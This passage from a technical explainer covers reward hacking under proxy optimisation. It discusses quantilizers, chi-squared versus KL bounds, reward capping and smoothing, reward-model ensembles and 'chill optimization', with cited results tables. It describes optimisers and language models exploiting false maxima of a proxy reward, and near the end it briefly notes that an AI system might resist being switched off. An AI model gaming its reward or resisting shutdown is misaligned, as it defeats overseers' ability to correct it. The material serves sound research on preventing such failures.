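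Carey tested quantilizers on three simulated tasks, using human demonstrations as the starting distribution. In one, the proxy rewarded a hopping robot for leaning forward, and full optimisation made it lean until it fell over. Quantilizers beat full optimisation in all three tasks. Only the quantilizer with q = 0.01 clearly beat imitation on the hopping task, and on the other two tasks quantilizers did somewhat worse than imitation. These quantilizers were neural networks trained on the best demonstrations, so they only approximated the method in the proof.

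### Correlation and chi-squared divergence

People usually choose a proxy because it tracks true value in ordinary conditions. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2025) accordingly defines a proxy as a reward whose correlation r with the true reward is positive across the situations and actions that a base policy visits. Reward hacking occurs if a policy optimised for the proxy has a lower true return than the base policy.

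Let p be the base policy's distribution and p′ the distribution after optimisation. Measure the gains in true value and in proxy score in standard deviations under p. The theorem is

gain in true value ≥ (1/r) × [gain in proxy score − √((1 − r²) χ²)].

Here χ² is the chi-squared divergence, which is the average of p′(x)/p(x) under p′, minus 1. The theorem requires p′ to put no probability on anything the base policy never visits.

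To prove the theorem, we rescale f and g to have mean 0 and variance 1 under p. Then g − r f has mean 0 and variance 1 − r². By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, moving from p to p′ changes the average of any function by at most its standard deviation times √χ². The average of g − r f under p′ is therefore at most √((1 − r²) χ²). Rearranging gives the theorem.

The junction where the crash starts with a probability of 0.01 has a starting correlation of 0.89. Under Boltzmann weighting, the theorem gives these guarantees:

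| k | χ² | Guaranteed true value | Actual true value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.660 | 0.660 |
| 5 | 0.65 | 0.754 | 0.794 |
| 10 | 1.51 | 0.771 | 0.815 |
| 20 | 4.21 | 0.719 | 0.735 |
| 35 | 24.8 | 0.437 | 0.449 |

The guarantee is highest near k = 10, and true value peaks near k = 9. Stopping where the guarantee is highest would lose almost no true value.

But they would need to know r, which depends on the crash. A sample of 50 starting states has a 60% chance of containing no crash. The proxy would then match true value perfectly in the sample, the estimated correlation would be 1, and the penalty would disappear.

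### Why KL divergence gives a weaker bound

Laidlaw and colleagues argue informally that chi-squared divergence penalises unusual behaviour more heavily than KL divergence does, because it grows with the ratio of new to old probability rather than with the ratio's logarithm.

No similar theorem can hold for KL divergence. Suppose the proxy overrates a region of starting probability v by s/√v. This error adds about s² to the variance, however small v is, so it barely changes the correlation if s is small. Moving a probability of √v into the region produces an average error of s. The chi-squared divergence of that move is about 1 for every small v, but its KL divergence tends to zero as v does, and is only 0.006 nats when v is one in a million. This counterexample is closely related to the failure of KL penalties under heavy-tailed errors.

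Errors on a bounded set can't grow indefinitely, but the choice of divergence still matters. Suppose a false maximum starts with a probability of one in a million. Each limit in the table is looser than the one above it, so anything that meets one also meets those below.

| Limit on optimisation | Highest possible probability of the false maximum |
|---|---|
| No state becomes more than twice as likely | 0.0002% |
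| Chi-squared divergence at most 1 | 0.1% |
| KL divergence at most 0.69 nats | 6.8% |

Laidlaw and colleagues compared penalties in five settings. In one, a policy gives insulin to simulated diabetes patients, and the proxy puts too much weight on the cost of insulin. In another, self-driving cars maximise average traffic speed, which they can do by blocking a motorway's on-ramps so that the cars already on it move freely. The table gives median true reward over five runs, where higher is better. The traffic and insulin figures are in thousands.

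| Setting | Base policy | Proxy with no limit | KL penalty on actions | Chi-squared penalty on occupancy | Trained on true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.33 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
| Pandemic restrictions | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −11.17 | −2.65 |
| Insulin | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −47.6 | −43.4 |
| Language model | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.81 | 16.94 | not tested |
| Watering tomatoes | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.33 | 9.17 | 8.54 |

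Most of the improvement on the insulin task came from penalising changes in occupancy rather than actions. A KL penalty on occupancy scored −48.9, nearly as good as the chi-squared penalty. One slightly smaller dose looks harmless, but such doses over many steps move a patient's glucose far outside the healthy range. For a language model that writes a single response, the penalties on actions and occupancy are the same, and chi-squared divergence had only a small advantage.

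These results use the best penalty strength in each case, which a developer without access to the true reward couldn't choose as reliably. The theorem also doesn't guarantee any improvement. For every correlation between 0 and 1, the paper constructs a problem where some policy improves both rewards but the guaranteed gain never rises above zero.

### Capping and reshaping the reward

Developers can also cap the scores. Suppose good responses score 3 points above a reference response, and a false maximum scores 8 points above the reference but starts out a million times rarer than the good responses. By the earlier crossover formula, the false maximum overtakes the good responses at k ≈ 2.8. Capping scores at 5 points raises this to about 6.9. Capping them at 3 creates a tie, so under Boltzmann weighting the false maximum stays a million times rarer at every k. To prevent the crossover entirely,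 the cap must be no higher than the score good responses can reach. Even then, an optimiser that breaks ties badly could still choose the false maximum.

*Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF* (Fu, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) recommends a smooth curve instead. A response's new reward is the Bradley–Terry probability that people would prefer it to the reference, which levels off as the score rises. In the example, the false maximum's lead shrinks from 5 points to 0.047, and the crossover moves to k ≈ 293. But the lead of good responses over the reference also shrinks, from 3 points to 0.45. It therefore takes about 106 times as much optimising power as before to shift probability to the false maximum, and 6.6 times as much to get ordinary improvement, a net gain of about sixteenfold.

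The curve never changes the order of the scores, so under unlimited optimisation the false maximum still wins.

Fu and colleagues trained a language model with 2 billion parameters for one pass through the data, then had another model compare its responses with those of the starting model. A length-adjusted win rate of 50% would mean no change.

| Reward used in training | Win rate |
|---|---|
| Original score | 0.1% |
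| Score clipped to one standard deviation around the running mean | 0.0% |
| Average of five reward models' weights | 60.7% |
| Score rescaled by its running minimum and maximum | 67.0% |
| Smooth curve | 70.8% |

The clipping may have failed because its limits rise with the average score, so they never act as a fixed cap. Fu and colleagues report that the smooth curve does little to raise the peak win rate during training. Its main benefit is that performance stays high for longer, so the exact stopping point matters less. The curve also helped less with a training method that has no critic (a network that predicts future reward), so some of the benefit probably comes from steadier training rather than a better proxy.

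### Using several reward models

If reward models make different mistakes, combining them can remove a false maximum found in only one of them. *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (2026) lists three ways to combine their scores: take the average, take the lowest, or take the average minus a penalty for disagreement. Suppose one of five models scores a worthless response at 1 and the others score it at 0. Averaging gives that response 0.2, so any response with a higher average beats it. Taking the lowest score gives it 0.

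According to *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025), taking the lowest score gives a guarantee if, for every response, at least one model doesn't overestimate its true value. The lowest score then never exceeds the true value, so the response that the optimiser picks is worth at least as much as the highest of these lowest scores. However, the optimiser can reject an excellent response because a single model underrates it. *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* (2026) applies the same rule to a method that trains directly on comparisons, without a separate reward model.

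No rule for combining the scores helps if all the models share a false maximum, because they then all give the bad response a very high score. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (Afrin and Shihab, 2026) shows that the scores alone can't reveal such an error. Adding any amount to a response's true value and subtracting it from every model's error leaves all the scores unchanged. Detecting a shared error takes outside evidence, such as an exact check of the answer.

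Adding more models quickly stops helping too. If the errors of J models each have variance σ² and an average correlation of ρ, their average has an error variance of

σ² (1/J + ρ (J − 1)/J).

With ρ = 0.5, this is 0.60σ² for five models and 0.505σ² for a hundred. Afrin and Shihab also show that, under best-of-n, the selected response is on average worth at most 2√(2s² ln n) less than the best of the n, where s² limits how heavy the tails of the averaged error can be.

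A narrow false maximum makes s² much larger than the variance. If all the models overrate a one-in-a-million region by 1, this adds about 0.000001 to the variance, but s² must be at least 0.036. A small measured variance is therefore no evidence that the bound is small.

*Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) instead trains the reward model to give low scores to responses from a language model that is learning to score highly. This can lower a false maximum once the language model has found it, but gives no direct reason to expect lower scores at false maxima it hasn't found.

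### Changing the proxy along the way

All these methods keep the same proxy. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also prove a result about changing it, which Neth discusses. At each point, the proxy includes only the attributes with the highest and lowest sensitivity (true value gained per unit of cost), while all other attributes stay fixed. If Compactness holds, this process converges to the best feasible state.

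The content recommendation system from earlier shows why. With revenue and engagement at 1 and diversity and well-being at 7, revenue has one of the highest sensitivities and well-being one of the lowest. Maximising the sum of revenue and well-being with the other two fixed brings both to 5 and raises total true value from 16 to 18. Then doing the same for engagement and diversity raises the total to 20, the highest possible. Optimising a fixed proxy of revenue and engagement led to a total of 14.1.

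Neth replies that the method requires measurements people lack, which is why they needed a proxy in the first place. Every attribute may need to enter the proxy at some point, so people must be able to measure all of them. Calculating sensitivities also requires measuring true value. The attributes outside the current proxy must stay fixed too, which is hard to ensure without measuring them.

Neth's weaker proposal is "chill optimization". People optimise the best proxy they have, stop if things start getting worse, and look for a better proxy. They need to know only whether true value is rising or falling. The geometric stopping rule for reinforcement learning has a similar aim but relies on an estimated angle between the proxy and true rewards. Neth's method doesn't guarantee an improvement, because true value may fall immediately. An AI system might also resist being switched off.

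It also depends on noticing in time that true value is falling. Harm may appear only after a delay, and Neth adds that true value can fall for unrelated reasons, such as a natural disaster. Even without these complications, a growing risk of a rare accident is hard to notice. At the junction where the probability of a crash starts at one in a million, true value peaks near k = 40. By k = 70 a crash is about 20 times as likely as at the peak, but the probability is still only 0.3%, so someone who watched 100 runs would have about a 72% chance of seeing no crash at all. At k = 100 the probability is 6%, and they would almost certainly see several crashes, but the harm would already have been done.
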